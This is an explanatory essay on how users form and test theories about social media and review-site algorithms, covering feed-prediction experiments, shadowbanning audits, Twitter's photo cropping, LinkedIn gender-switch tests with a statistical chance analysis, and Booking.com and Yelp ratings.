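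These results explain how a language model can be easier to predict than a word count. Participants who suspect that well-written posts are ranked first can judge the writing themselves and will mostly agree with GPT-4o, without following the billions of calculations behind its ratings. Counting "I", "me" and "my" takes only a few lines of code, and a participant could do it by hand. But people who read political posts look at the opinions and the number of likes, and few of them think of counting pronouns.

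Part of the result is true almost by definition, since people who think of the right idea and apply it as the algorithm does will predict well. The researchers also decided themselves which algorithms met which conditions, although they registered their hypothesis before collecting the data. More surprisingly, accuracy dropped sharply when a single condition failed. For example, adding noise to the like counts left the idea as familiar and simple as before, but accuracy fell to just over 60%.

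Participants also described the rule they thought the algorithm followed. Only 133 of the 1,250 got it completely or mostly right, and 125 of those had one of the five algorithms that met all three conditions. People who had the rule exactly right predicted 97.5% of the pairs correctly, compared with 55% for people who had it completely wrong. Participants therefore had much more trouble thinking of the correct rule than applying it. Among those whose algorithm ignored engagement, 44% still believed that it used likes, replies or similar counts. The equivalent figures were 19% for posting time and 17% for political leaning.

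### Right for the wrong reason

Some participants predicted well with a wrong theory. One always ranked the post with fewer words higher and scored 87%, though the real rule combined likes, retweets and views. Two people whose feed ranked posts by first-person pronouns got nearly everything right by ranking posts that were 15, 16 or 17 days old lower. In this set of posts, the features they used happened to correlate with the ones the feeds used. Ranking by likes also gave the same order as ranking by replies, retweets or views in every pair the researchers checked.

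A user's theory can predict what an algorithm does but be wrong about why. If likes and retweets put posts in the same order, someone who believed that a likes-based feed used retweets could predict its ranking perfectly. But they would waste their effort if they asked followers for retweets. Theories about bias have the same problem. Suppose a professional network gives less reach to posts about nursing, and most of the nurses on it are women. A user who thinks the network demotes women and a user who thinks it demotes nursing will both predict that many women's posts do badly. They will disagree about a male nurse's posts on nursing, but may not see enough male nurses in their own feeds to find out who is right. A company would need to know which theory is right to fix the problem.

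### What a laboratory feed leaves out

Popowski's participants had several advantages over ordinary users. They saw the posts the algorithm ranked lowest, which a real feed would rarely show. They got an immediate, truthful answer to every practice question. Their feed dealt only with politics, so differences in tone stood out more than they would among recipes and holiday photos. The algorithm also stayed the same throughout and was the same for everyone, whereas platforms change and personalise their feeds.

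Ordinary users also have some advantages. They can watch a feed for months and compare notes with friends, while the participants had about 20 minutes alone. A personalised feed may also be easy to predict in a general way, because everyone can grasp the idea that "it shows me what I like", but Popowski and colleagues did not test this.

The researchers expected people to do worse on many real feeds, because those combine too many different aims to be compact. X's formula, for example, combines fifteen predicted actions, including lingering on a post, which isn't among the counts displayed under it. By these standards, a real feed is more like the algorithms that people predicted correctly 54% of the time, though we can't derive a figure for X or TikTok from the experiment.

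### Why wrong theories survive

Many TikTok users believe that if they like a video, the app will immediately show them more of the same. Masood, Kannan and colleagues (2026), in *Counting How the Seconds Count*, tested this belief with viewing histories donated by 100 users, 66 of which came with a list of liked videos. They used an AI model to produce an embedding of each video's content and measured how similar two videos were by the distance between their embeddings. They then compared the videos users saw just before and just after each of about 83,000 likes.

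On average, the videos shown after a like were further from the liked video than those shown before it, the opposite of what should have happened if the belief were right. The difference was largest for the ten videos immediately before and after the like, at 4.6 points. On the same scale, two gaming videos were 28 points apart, and a gaming video and a concert video were about 58 apart. Sharing a video gave the same result.

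Likes may still affect the feed. Masood and colleagues suggest that people tend to like a video after seeing several similar ones, so the feed might have been about to move on anyway, and it might have moved further without the like. A like could also take effect slowly. In the browser version the researchers studied, TikTok loaded between five and eleven videos at a time, so some of the next videos had probably loaded before the user pressed the button. The study is evidence against an immediate response that users could notice, but it doesn't show what likes do over weeks.

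The belief is nevertheless easy to hold. Somebody who likes a cooking video during a run of cooking videos will often see another one soon, and it will seem to be a response to the like. People also remember hits better than misses. One woman in Bucher's study was sleeping on a leaking air mattress when she saw an advertisement for air mattresses on Facebook. Bucher acknowledges that this may have been a coincidence. If someone sees 50 advertisements a day, and each has a 1 in 1,000 chance of matching something in that person's day, luck alone will produce a match about every 20 days. The person will tell their friends about the match and forget the other 999 advertisements.

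Luck also misleads people who experiment. Suppose half of a creator's posts do better than usual and half do worse, purely by chance, and the creator adds a new hashtag to the next three. The chance that all three do better than usual is 1 in 8. If 1,000 creators try the hashtag, about 125 of them will see three successes, and they are the most likely to recommend it.

Even a wrong theory can lead to useful behaviour. A student from India who posted photos of life in America told DeVito and colleagues that hardly anyone had looked at the photos. While searching Instagram for news of a football tournament, the student noticed that the results seemed to depend on hashtags, began using them and gained the audience they wanted. The student concluded that hashtags were the main factor in a post's distribution. The new viewers may have just found the photos through search, but the student had little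 reason to care. DeVito and colleagues call such a theory "good enough".

Platforms also change without telling anyone what they changed. DeVito describes an imaginary user who hides her queer posts from her family by tagging them with topics that would not interest her relatives. The tags work for a month, until Facebook alters something. Most participants in DeVito's seven-week study had noticed changes in how algorithms behaved, but when DeVito asked specifically about changes to an algorithm, slightly under half of those they listed were really changes to features, such as new buttons and layouts. Users can therefore keep believing a theory after a change has made it wrong, or blame updates for the failures of a theory that was never correct.

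People also protect a theory by making it vaguer. More than 50 of Popowski's participants added factors when they got a practice question wrong. One began with the time of posting, added replies and retweets after some wrong answers, and then wondered whether politics mattered too. Such a list is very hard to disprove because, without a weight for each factor, it can explain almost any order after the fact. Participants did this even though they were told the right answer every time. On a real platform, nobody tells users the right answer, and a creator whose post fails can't see how it would have done with a different title or a different face.

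People may also be reluctant to give up a theory because it is useful in other ways. *Navigating Algorithmic Opacity* (2026), a study of drivers of partly self-driving cars, notes that folk theories of social media are often technically wrong but help users feel in control.

### Shadowbanning

The best-known folk theory about social media is that platforms secretly hide certain people's posts, a practice users call shadowbanning. *Setting the Record Straighter on Shadow Banning* (2020) uses the word for any of a wide range of techniques that artificially limit the visibility of particular users or posts. The affected person can still post as usual and is not notified. For the study, researchers built a program that automatically checked Twitter accounts for signs of shadowbanning.

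People most often infer a shadowban from a drop in engagement. *Auditing Differential Visibility of Political Content on TikTok* (Ibrahim and Girmay, 2026) cites a representative American survey by Nicholas (2022) in which 44% of users who diagnosed their own shadowbans did so this way, and 42% looked for their posts from a second account. A second account can reveal that a post has vanished from search results. A drop in engagement is much weaker evidence, because it could equally come from a dull post, a holiday weekend, stronger competition or a ranking change that affected everyone.

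The suspicion is plausible. Platforms increasingly demote "borderline" posts, which are offensive but break no rule, instead of removing them. They typically don't tell the author or the viewers, according to *Filtering Offensive Content Changes Its Visibility but Not User Behavior* (2026), which reports two randomised trials with 200,000 users of the neighbourhood network Nextdoor. Platforms may also limit spam, repetitive posts or links to competitors. *Revealing The Secret Power* (2024) reports that Twitter used to deny shadowbanning anyone, but that its terms of service began to acknowledge such practices in 2024.

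Companies and users can disagree about whether shadowbanning happens because they define it differently. A company that uses "shadowban" only for hiding all of someone's posts from everyone else can truthfully deny doing it while demoting thousands of posts a day, but a user who applies the word to any hidden loss of reach will think the company is lying. Ordinary ranking makes the question harder to settle, because a feed that predicts few likes for a post will show it to fewer people even if nobody decided to punish its author.

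Measurements have mostly found less shadowbanning than users suspect, though they don't rule it out. Ibrahim and Girmay report that Jaidka, Mukerjee and Lelkes (2023) repeatedly tested about 25,000 American Twitter accounts and found that shadowbans were rare and concentrated among accounts that behaved like bots. But large hidden differences in reach do occur. Huszár and colleagues (2022) used a randomised experiment on Twitter to estimate that Twitter's algorithm amplified right-leaning content in six of the seven countries studied.

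Ibrahim and Girmay tracked 2,753 TikTok videos from 67 accounts in April 2026 to find out whether the platform suppresses one side of political arguments. The accounts took opposing sides on Donald Trump, Israel and Palestine, or American immigration enforcement, though the last topic had too few videos to be informative. Every hour, the researchers recorded each video's views and divided them by the account's follower count. When they treated every hourly reading as a separate piece of evidence, the two sides differed enormously, with a calculated probability below 1 in 10^140 that such a gap would arise by chance. The gap disappeared when they compared accounts using one figure for each.

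The first calculation was wrong because a video's view count at three o'clock is almost the same as its count at two, so a hundred readings of one popular video provide little more information than one. Ibrahim and Girmay calculated that their 173,050 readings of videos on the three topics contained about as much information as 960 independent videos, and those videos came from only a few dozen accounts. They also randomly shuffled the political labels among the accounts to remove any real difference. With the first method, the difference was still significant 95% of the time, compared with 4% for the method that used whole accounts.

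The two sides also differed in follower count and language. The typical pro-Palestinian account had 3.6 times as many followers as the typical pro-Israeli one. Views rise less than proportionally with followers, so dividing views by followers makes large accounts look suppressed. The pro-Palestinian accounts also posted mostly in Arabic. A creator who compares their own views with a rival's faces the same problems and has far less data.

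One difference remained, which was that anti-Trump and pro-Palestinian videos got more likes, shares and saves per view than videos on the other side. Ibrahim and Girmay think that, for these accounts, an unusually keen audience better explains what people take for a shadowban. Someone whose video gets many likes for its number of views may well feel that it deserved to reach more people.

However, their result doesn't rule out considerable suppression, because with so few accounts they could exclude only fairly large differences. If every pro-Trump account were paired with every anti-Trump account, the data would be compatible with the pro-Trump account having the greater reach in 70% of the pairs and the anti-Trump account in 30%, which many people would consider a serious imbalance. The design also can't detect the demotion of a single video. And because it compared political opinions,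 it doesn't test the theory of Karizat's participants that TikTok holds people back because of their race, body or disability.

In *"Shadowbanning is not a thing"* (2023), the communication scholar Kelley Cotter argues that companies use their position as the only ones who can see the whole system to make users doubt what they have correctly observed. She calls this "black box gaslighting". Her argument is strongest when a company's denial mixes up an observation with its explanation. Someone who complains that their views have halved because the platform is hiding their posts is reporting a drop, which they can check against their own statistics, and offering a theory about its cause. The company may know that the theory is wrong, but the views have still halved. The company's denial of the theory may also be wrong. Twitter users who stopped believing in shadowbanning because the company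 denied it could have read about such practices in its 2024 terms of service.

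## How users test a suspicion of bias

People who suspect an algorithm of bias can argue with the company or run an experiment. Shen and colleagues collected 15 cases in which users investigated a system themselves, and divided the process into four phases. In *initiation*, someone notices a troubling result during ordinary use. In *awareness raising*, they tell other people. In *hypothesising and testing*, users propose causes and test them. In *remediation*, they press the company for a change or repair the damage themselves. Some of these everyday audits stop early, and others go back and forth between phases.

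How much testing a complaint needs depends on the kind of harm alleged. When Google Photos labelled a picture of Black people "gorillas", one picture was enough, because nobody thought any rate of that mistake was acceptable. Shen and colleagues call this an instance-based audit. A comparison-based audit is needed when the harm lies in a pattern, because one result then proves little. The researcher Latanya Sweeney searched for her own name and saw an advertisement suggesting she had an arrest record. To find out whether this was discrimination, she had to search for many names and compare the results for Black-sounding names with the rest. Complaints about reach nearly always need a comparison, since there is nothing inherently wrong with few people seeing a post.

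### Twitter's cropped photos

In September 2020, a researcher named Madland was trying to help a Black colleague whose head kept disappearing on Zoom, apparently because the software did not recognise his face. Madland, who is white, posted a screenshot of them both on Twitter. Twitter cropped wide pictures to fit the feed, and its preview showed only Madland. He flipped the picture to swap their positions, but the preview still showed only him.

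Another user made a very long picture with the white senator Mitch McConnell at one end and Barack Obama at the other, and the preview showed McConnell whichever end he was on. Somebody suggested that the tie colors might explain this, since McConnell's was red and Obama's was blue. The user swapped the ties, and the preview still showed McConnell. People then tried different backgrounds, contrast levels and numbers of faces, as well as cartoon characters and dogs. A Twitter engineer said in the discussion that the cropping software did not use face recognition.

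Flipping the picture ruled out position as the explanation for that picture, and swapping the ties ruled out the ties, but these tests could not show how often the software favored white faces in general. The software gave every point in a picture a saliency score, an estimate of how likely people are to look there first, and placed the crop around the highest-scoring point. If one face scored even slightly higher than another, the crop centered on it every time anyone posted the same picture, so a thousand people trying the McConnell picture would have learned about only one pair of photos.

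At least one user ran 92 trials with a standard set of portraits. The software chose Black faces more often than white ones, the opposite of what the famous examples suggested. But with 92 trials, the margin of error is about ten percentage points.

Twitter's own test before launch was not much bigger. The company wrote in *Transparency around image cropping and changes to come* (2020) that it had combined two faces in one image 200 times for each pair of groups, such as white and Black, and that its analyses had shown no racial or gender bias. The margin of error for 200 trials is about seven percentage points. If the software really chose white faces 54% of the time, a test of that size would detect the preference only about one time in five.

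### The larger study

Twitter researchers Yee, Tantipongpipat and Mishra then repeated the test in *Image Cropping on Twitter* (2021), with 10,000 trials for each pair of groups. They used photos of celebrities whose race and gender are recorded in the Wikidata database. Twitter's *Sharing learnings about our image cropping algorithm* (2021) gives the results as differences from an even split, so a "4% difference" means the algorithm chose one group 54% of the time and the other 46%.

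| Comparison | Share of crops that chose the first group |
|---|---|
| Women and men | 58% |
| White people and Black people | 54% |
| White women and Black women | 57% |
| White men and Black men | 52% |

Users were right that the software favoured white people, but the bias was far weaker than the McConnell pictures suggested. Some users had also posted examples in which the crop favoured men over women, but the researchers found that it clearly favoured women.

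The preference for white faces also depended on how the researchers presented the photos. When they scored each photo separately instead of joining two together, the preference shrank among women and reversed among men. Yee and colleagues speculate that the software responded to contrast. Most of the celebrity photos had dark backgrounds, against which light skin stands out, whereas the user who ran 92 trials had used portraits on white backgrounds. This would explain why two reasonable tests gave opposite results. The large study's ten thousand trials reduce the margin of error to one percentage point for its collection of photos, but another collection could give a different result.

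In January 2019, a user noticed that Twitter's preview of a news story cut off the heads of two women and focused on their chests, while it kept the heads of two men. Few people joined the complaint, and it had little effect. Yee and colleagues later checked 100 tall photos of each gender and found that at most three per gender were cropped away from the head, usually to something like the number on a sports shirt. They found no evidence that the 2019 crop, though real, was typical.

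Twitter started testing uncropped previews in March 2021, two months before it published the study, and then showed standard-sized photos in full to everyone on its iPhone and Android apps. Yee and colleagues argued that even a perfectly balanced crop would leave a machine to decide which person in a photo mattered, and Twitter concluded that people should make that decision themselves. Automatic cropping was easy to remove because nobody needs it, but a feed still has to put posts in some order.

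### Women who became men on LinkedIn

The marketing executive Cindy Gallop, who has more than 140,000 followers on LinkedIn, saw her reach drop sharply in 2025. That summer, she and another entrepreneur, Jane Evans, asked two men to publish the same post at the same time as they did. Telford reports in *Why women on LinkedIn are masquerading as men* (Washington Post) that Gallop's post reached about 800 people, while each of the men got several thousand impressions.

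The petition *Calling for Fair Visibility for All on LinkedIn* (Evans, 2025) reports each person's reach as a percentage of their followers: 0.6% for Gallop, 8% for Evans, and 51% and 143% for the men. Dividing by followers makes large accounts look worse, as it did in Ibrahim and Girmay's TikTok study, and the women had more than 154,000 followers between them while the men had about 9,400. But Gallop also reached fewer people in total than either man, which is odd for such a large account.

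Evans writes that this test was meant to find out who could say what, because she and Gallop already felt sure about gender, though people usually describe it as a test of gender. The post was full of words that the Trump administration had banned from a government website, plus "goddess" and "feminist". All four people posted the same words, so the gap between them can only be explained by other differences, such as their followers' interests, how active those followers still were and how well each author's earlier posts had done. A test with two women and two men can't separate gender from these differences.

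By November, women were running a different experiment under the hashtag #WearthePants. They changed their own profiles to male and compared their reach before and after. This is a better design than comparing four different people because the person and most of the followers stay the same. However, some participants changed a single setting and others changed nearly everything a reader could see. The table gives results from Telford and three other sources: Rosseinsky, in *Do women really need to pretend they are men on LinkedIn*, Hinchliffe (2025), in *Does white men’s content get seen by more people on LinkedIn?*, and TechFinitive's *Minding the LinkedIn gender gap*.

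| Tester | What changed | Reported result | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Megan Cornish | Gender, profile text and wording of posts, for a week | Post views up 399% | Rosseinsky |
| Lucy Ferguson | Name, for 24 hours | Impressions up 818% on the previous seven days | Hinchliffe |
| Simone Bonnett | Gender, pronouns, name and photo | Impressions up 300% | TechFinitive |
| Rosie Taylor | Gender setting only | People reached up 220% | Hinchliffe |
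| Felice Ayling | Gender setting only | Impressions more than doubled over about three months | Rosseinsky |
| Rachel Maron | Pronouns removed, then gender setting | Reposted content went from under 150 impressions to 30,717 | Telford |
| Cass Cooper | Profile presented as a man's | Reach fell | Telford |
| Frank Dias | Gender, from male to female | Engagement fell | TechFinitive |

Cooper, a Black writer, had suspected that the white women's results would not apply to everyone. She thought her reach fell because LinkedIn now treated her as a Black man. But according to Telford, Cooper first presented herself as a white man and lost most of her reach, then did even worse as a Black man. If both versions lost reach, race alone can't be the reason. Telford also looked through hundreds of posts and comments and found women and men who had switched and seen no meaningful change.

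LinkedIn's head of responsible AI, Sakshi Jain, denied that the company's systems use age, race or gender to decide who sees a post. She wrote that LinkedIn had tested some of the users' comparisons and found that gender and pronouns had not affected how it distributed the posts. Her statement, as quoted in Social Media Today's *Does LinkedIn's algorithm promote male profiles over female?*, doesn't include the number of posts tested or the smallest difference the tests could have detected.

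### Five explanations

If LinkedIn used **gender as a signal**, changing the setting alone would change a member's reach. Taylor's and Ayling's results are the most relevant to this explanation. Ayling's test is unusually good for an informal one, because she kept writing as before and says she forgot about the change within a day, so she is unlikely to have behaved differently. But she had no comparison account that stayed female over the same three months, and she called her test "in no way scientific". LinkedIn denies this explanation more directly than the others. It keeps data on members' gender to check for unequal treatment, but a company can do that without using the data for ranking.

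**Writing style could be a proxy for gender.** LinkedIn could favour a style that men use more often even if, as it says, it doesn't use gender. Cornish had ChatGPT rewrite her profile and some old posts to sound more "male coded", and it replaced words such as "communicator" with phrases about "driving ethical growth". Her test can't separate the effect of the gender setting from that of the new wording. She suspected the wording, because her post about the experiment, written in her own voice, did worse than the ones in the borrowed style.

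The consultant Martyn Redstone argued for it when Sowash interviewed him on the podcast *Does LinkedIn Hate Women?* He relied partly on a LinkedIn research paper about a language model that reads members' profiles and activity as text. The paper may not describe the feed these women were using, since Hertel and colleagues found that such a ranker never outperformed the existing one. A profile's wording could still matter through the language model that condenses profiles.

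**Readers could be biased.** If people are more inclined to read a post by Simon than the same post by Simone, the system will record more interest in Simon's and show it to more people. The feed would then amplify a bias that began with readers. This could explain some of the rise when a woman changes her name and photo, but not a rise after a change that readers don't see. Social Media Today points out that some testers changed only the gender field in their settings.

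The fourth explanation is novelty. The brand consultant Rachel Fairley switched on International Men's Day and wrote about it, and within two hours people had reposted her 55 times. Her earlier posts had been getting 30 to 300 views. A woman posting under a new name during a public row about sexism is more interesting than the same woman giving advice about brands. Fairley objected that people must see a post before they can share it, and that her older posts were doing better too. But a feed shows every post to a few people first, then to more if they respond. Visitors who come to read about the switch may also look at her older posts.

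The last explanation is **chance**, and it could produce many of these results on its own.

### How much luck can do

A LinkedIn user's reach can vary widely from week to week. Walker (2025) reported in *You Are Probably Not Being Shadow Banned on LinkedIn* that six times between January and mid-May, his impressions fell by more than 60% from one week to the next. He attributed the drops to some posts being better than others.

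Reach tends to rise and fall by multiples, so it is easier to analyse its logarithm. Assume, for illustration, that the natural logarithm of a person's weekly reach varies around a steady average with a standard deviation of 0.8. In about two weeks out of three, their reach will then be between 0.45 and 2.2 times its typical value. A tester compares two weeks, and both vary, so the standard deviation of the difference is larger: 0.8 × √2, or about 1.13. Reach doubles when the logarithm rises by ln 2, or 0.69. If the variation follows a normal distribution and the weeks are independent,

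P(reach at least doubles) = P(Z > 0.69 / 1.13) = P(Z > 0.61) ≈ 27%

where Z is a standard normal variable. About 27 in 100 testers would see their reach double or better even if the switch did nothing at all. The same calculation gives the chance of larger rises:

| Reported rise | Multiple of the earlier reach | Probability with no effect |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 2 | 27% |
| 200% | 3 | 17% |
| 400% | 5 | 8% |
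| 818% | 9.2 | 2.5% |

If 1,000 people switched, about 25 would match Ferguson's rise by chance. The standard deviation of 0.8 is an assumption, but not an excessive one. It implies that reach falls by more than 60% in about one week in five. At that rate, Walker would have had about four such weeks over the same period, rather than six. Ferguson also measured a single day, and single days vary more than whole weeks.

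The model predicts that another 27% of testers will lose at least half their reach by chance, so Cooper's and Dias's losses need no special explanation either. Maron's rise from 150 impressions to 30,717, a factor of more than 200, would almost never happen under these assumptions. It calls for some explanation besides ordinary weekly variation, but her result alone isn't enough to identify which one. Single posts occasionally spread far beyond an author's usual audience, which a normal distribution doesn't capture, and Maron had been writing publicly about her switch.

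People are most likely to try a remedy when things are going badly, and a bad week is usually followed by a better one, which makes lucky results more common. If someone switches after a week in which the logarithm of their reach was one standard deviation below average, the chance that their reach at least doubles the following week rises from 27% to 55%, again assuming the switch has no effect. This doesn't apply to someone whose reach fell months ago and stayed low, as several of the women described, because the low level is then the new average.

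People then decide whether to publish what they found. Suppose 1,000 people switch, and 270 see their reach double even though the switch has no effect. If 60% of those 270 post about it but only 10% of the other 730 do, readers will find 162 reports of a doubling and 73 of anything else, so about 69% of the published tests will appear to confirm the theory. The feed may widen the gap further, because "my reach went up fivefold" attracts more readers than "nothing happened". Dozens of successful tests are therefore much weaker evidence than they seem unless somebody knows how many people tried the switch.

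The women may still have been right. A real effect would produce the same kind of posts, mixed in with those due to luck, so these tests can't distinguish a real effect from luck alone.

### A test that could decide

A better test would change one thing at a time. The explanations make different predictions about what should happen:

| Explanation | Only the hidden gender setting changes | Only the visible name and photo change | Only the wording changes |
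|---|---|---|---|
| Gender setting as a signal | Reach changes | No change | No change |
| Writing style as a proxy | No change | No change | Reach changes |
| Readers' own bias | No change | Reach changes | Reach may change |
| Novelty | No change, if nobody mentions it | Reach rises, then fades | Little change |
| Chance | No consistent change | No consistent change | No consistent change |

A system could also infer gender from a name or photo, so a change in the middle column would not by itself prove that the readers were biased. The left-hand column gives the clearest result because readers can't react to a setting they can't see.

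Volunteers could test the effect of LinkedIn's gender setting without the company's help. Each would write two weeks of posts in advance, to avoid writing differently in the "male" week. A coin toss would then decide which week's posts went out under which setting. Volunteers would tell nobody about the switch until the end, and they would register before starting so that everyone's results counted, including unremarkable ones. Because the order would be random, seasonal changes, ranking updates and recoveries from bad weeks would be equally likely to help either setting.

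The number of volunteers needed depends on the size of the effect. About two dozen people could detect a doubling of reach, assuming the same weekly variation as before, the usual statistical standard and one week under each setting. More people than that have already published their results, so a shortage of testers was never the main problem. Detecting a 20% difference would take about 300 people, or about 75 if each spent four weeks under each setting. Reach may also depend on how earlier posts did, so an advantage from one week could carry over into the next. Leaving a gap between the weeks would reduce this problem but might not remove it.

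LinkedIn could quickly test whether the gender setting affects how posts are ranked. It could take a large sample of real posts, have the ranking system score each one for the same viewers with the author recorded as female and then as male, and compare the scores. Because no readers would be involved, luck and novelty could not affect the result. LinkedIn could also compare the scores of original and reworded posts to test whether wording acts as a proxy for gender.

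Readers' bias would still be difficult to judge. Suppose men's posts get more clicks than equally good posts by women because some readers prefer men. A ranker that predicts clicks accurately will place the women's posts lower. The system will pass if the company checks whether men's and women's posts with the same predicted clicks get the same reach, but fail if it checks whether equally good posts do. The second check also requires somebody to decide which posts are equally good. LinkedIn and its critics could run these two checks on the same data and each conclude that they were right.

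### What formal audits add

Researchers can hold more things constant than a single user can, and they know how many tests they ran. The following audits show which of the proposed mechanisms occur in other systems, but none of them tests whether LinkedIn's feed favours men.

The clearest evidence that a platform can use gender directly comes from Chinese job boards. For *Measuring Bias in Job Recommender Systems* (2024), Zhang and Kuhn created pairs of fictitious applicants on four boards, identical except for gender. The boards recommended some different jobs to the men and women in these pairs. The jobs recommended only to women offered somewhat lower wages, asked for less experience, and were described in noticeably more stereotypically feminine language. Zhang and Kuhn concluded that the boards mainly used the applicant's declared gender as an input. This is the test in the left-hand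 column of the table above, run with invented applicants who had no followers or history, and whose results did not depend on anyone choosing to post them. It makes the women's suspicion plausible in principle, though LinkedIn has denied doing what these boards apparently did.

In an experiment by Pagan and colleagues, language models favoured older authors because of the topics they wrote about. This supports the idea that bias can work through a proxy, and suggests that the proxy need not be style. A woman who writes about care work might lose reach to a man who writes about finance even if their styles are identical.

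An author's track record may also determine how widely a post spreads, a possibility the #WearthePants tests barely addressed. Bluesky, a rival to X, lets anyone publish a feed with its own ranking rules. For *Whose Posts Get Ranked*, Wang and Singhal (2026) recorded the top 50 posts of 1,366 such feeds about every ten minutes between February and April 2026. They looked for posts with identical text that different authors had published within two hours of each other. Most were news and sports headlines, fan hashtags or greetings. They found 64,853 sets of these posts competing for places in the same feed at the same time, which allowed a similar comparison to the one between Gallop's and her friends' posts, but on a much larger scale.

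In 33% of the sets, one copy made the top 50 and another didn't. In 6.8%, one copy was in the top ten while another was missing altogether. When an author the feed had not shown since the recording began competed with one it had, the newcomer's copy ranked higher only 16% of the time. Newcomers with more followers than their rivals still ranked lower 74% of the time. Pictures, hashtags and 302 other features of the posts had no detectable effect.

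Identical posts can therefore get very unequal exposure even when gender plays no part, and this can happen to accounts with many followers. This weakens the inference from Gallop's 800 readers to bias against women. But Gallop was not new to LinkedIn, so the result doesn't directly explain her case. If LinkedIn's feed also rewards recent success, a few poor weeks could reduce exposure in the weeks that follow, which would fit the sudden, lasting falls that many women described. Wang and Singhal did not assign the authors' histories at random, and most of the feeds keep their rules secret, so the pattern may have another cause. For example, a feed that accepts posts only from approved accounts would produce the same pattern without using past success.

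*An External Fairness Evaluation of LinkedIn Talent Search* (Behzad, Devic and colleagues, 2026) audited a different part of LinkedIn, the tool that recruiters use to find candidates. The researchers collected search results for many occupations and used software to infer the gender and race of the people listed. In many searches, minority groups were under-represented near the top. Some groups' positions also changed more from day to day than others', which matters because a recruiter may return to a search several times before contacting anyone.

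This shows unequal results on LinkedIn itself, measured across many people instead of one. It doesn't show that the system used gender or race, since a proxy could produce the same ranking. Behzad and colleagues also argue that some of the gaps in the first few places may be impossible to remove completely. This is partly because a group's exact share may not be a whole number of people. A group that makes up 12% of the qualified candidates, for example, would have an exact share of 0.6 of a person in the first five places.

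Outsiders would need LinkedIn's records to test its feed for bias, and the company has already let them query some. *Private Map-Secure Reduce* (2025) describes an audit that used records of 70 million times LinkedIn ranked a feed. The researchers wrote their analysis using mock data and never received the raw data. LinkedIn ran the analysis on the real records, and the system added random noise to the results to protect individual members. The audit compared 18 categories of industry and looked at job advertisements, so it did not compare men's and women's posts. Evans has petitioned LinkedIn for an independent audit of its feed, and one way to do this would be to run a similar query that breaks down the results by the gender members have entered in their settings.

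## How hidden ratings, credit limits and prices come to light

The women who tested LinkedIn's feed compared figures that swing widely from week to week. Credit limits and prices are easier to compare, because two people can see at once whose number is higher. But they have to think of doing so. Few people know their friends' credit limits, and a shopper who sees a dozen eggs for $4.79 has no reason to suspect that someone else is offered the same eggs for $3.99.

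Occasionally one person can find the problem alone. A guest who reviews a hotel knows which marks they gave it, so they can tell when the site turns those marks into a strange score. A borrower or shopper sees only the resulting credit limit or price and needs to compare it with someone else's.

### Booking.com's lowest score

Until 2019, the travel site Booking.com asked guests to mark six aspects of their stay: location, cleanliness, comfort, value, facilities and staff. Each mark counted as 2.5, 5, 7.5 or 10, and the guest's score for the hotel was the average of the six, according to *How manipulates you* (2017), a personal blog post on ro-che.info. Guests who chose the worst mark for everything expected to give a 0 or a 1, but their score came out as 2.5. InsideHook's *Does One of the Biggest Travel Booking Sites Inflate Its Ratings?* describes a Reddit user who posted a screenshot of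 this.

The high floor raised every score except a perfect one. Suppose half of a hotel's guests give it the worst marks throughout and the other half give it the best. Most people would expect a score of 5 out of 10, but the site would show (2.5 + 10) / 2 = 6.25. A hotel that would have scored *s* on a scale from 0 to 10 got

displayed score = 2.5 + 0.75 × *s*

| Share of guests giving the best marks (the rest give the worst) | Scale from 0 to 10 | Scale from 1 to 10 | Booking.com before 2019 |
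|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 1 | 2.5 |
| A quarter | 2.5 | 3.25 | 4.4 |
| Half | 5 | 5.5 | 6.25 |
| Three quarters | 7.5 | 7.75 | 8.1 |
| All | 10 | 10 | 10 |

In *Be Careful; Things Can Be Worse than They Appear*, Eslami, Vaccaro and colleagues (2017) compared the ratings of 803 hotels on three sites and found that one site's ratings were up to 37% higher than the others', especially for hotels of low to medium quality. They also studied the reviews of 162 guests who had discovered the problem independently. The site gave guests no forum to discuss it, so they used their hotel reviews to warn other readers about the rating system. Some tried to work out the formula or correct the score.

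Academics who study hotels had missed what these guests noticed. Mellinas, Martínez María-Dolores and Bernal García (2015), in *Booking.com*, pointed out that researchers who used the site's data had assumed its scale started at 0 or 1, when the lowest possible score was 2.5. An angry guest can produce that score with six clicks, but someone who downloads thousands of hotel averages will hardly ever see one near it, because nearly every guest would have to hate the hotel.

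People can disagree about whether the floor was a bias or just an odd scale. Online ratings often start at one star rather than zero, as ro-che.info concedes, and readers who knew the scale could have allowed for it. But most readers didn't know it, and a lower floor, with marks of 1, 4, 7 and 10, would also have given guests four evenly spaced choices. The floor also narrowed the differences between hotels. Hotels 2 points apart on a scale from 0 to 10 were only 1.5 apart on the site, which helped the worse one.

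In August 2019, Booking.com switched to a scale from 1 to 10 and let guests choose the overall score themselves. According to Revinate, a hotel software company, Booking.com told hotels that many of them had raised concerns about "the fairness and accuracy of guest review scores", so the guests' complaints may have had little to do with the change. Universidad de Lleida's *Las nuevas puntuaciones de Booking perjudican a los hoteles de nivel medio* (2021) reports a prediction that hotels rated 9 or more would lose one or two tenths of a point, while those rated below 6 could lose a whole point. Stretching the old scale to fit the new one gives similar figures, with an old 9 becoming 8.8 and an old 5 becoming 4.

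The researchers who made that prediction warned that hotel owners might blame the falling scores on the pandemic and try to fix problems that didn't exist. Booking.com changed the calculation again in January 2025 to give recent reviews more weight, as *The weight of a review* (2025) describes. An owner who takes a plain average of the reviews will now usually get a different score from the one Booking.com shows.

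### Yelp's missing reviews

Business owners on the review site Yelp had a harder job than Booking.com's guests because they were trying to explain what happened to reviews written by other people. Yelp uses an algorithm to pick out reviews that may be fake or unreliable, then moves them to a separate "not recommended" page and leaves them out of the business's star rating. *User Attitudes towards Algorithmic Opacity and Transparency in Online Reviewing Platforms* (Eslami, Vaccaro and colleagues, 2019) cites research showing that an extra half-star can make a restaurant up to 49% more likely to fill its seats.

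Reviewers can easily miss that Yelp filters reviews, because while they are logged in it shows them their own filtered review among the recommended ones. They have to log out or use another account to see what everyone else sees. Only 3 of the 15 users whom Eslami and colleagues interviewed knew about the filter. The researchers had messaged 134 users through the site to recruit more people, but Yelp took the messages for advertising and asked them to stop.

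Owners had more reason to watch their pages, and a growing number of them described the same sequence of events. A Yelp salesperson called to offer advertising, the owner declined, and soon afterwards good reviews that had been up for a long time disappeared into the filter. Some owners said that bad reviews came back out of it. They concluded that Yelp was punishing businesses that refused to pay. Yelp denied this. Owners complained to the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, and took Yelp to court, but the courts dismissed the lawsuits. (Eslami and colleagues give a figure of nearly 700, but apply it to complaints in one place and to lawsuits in another.)

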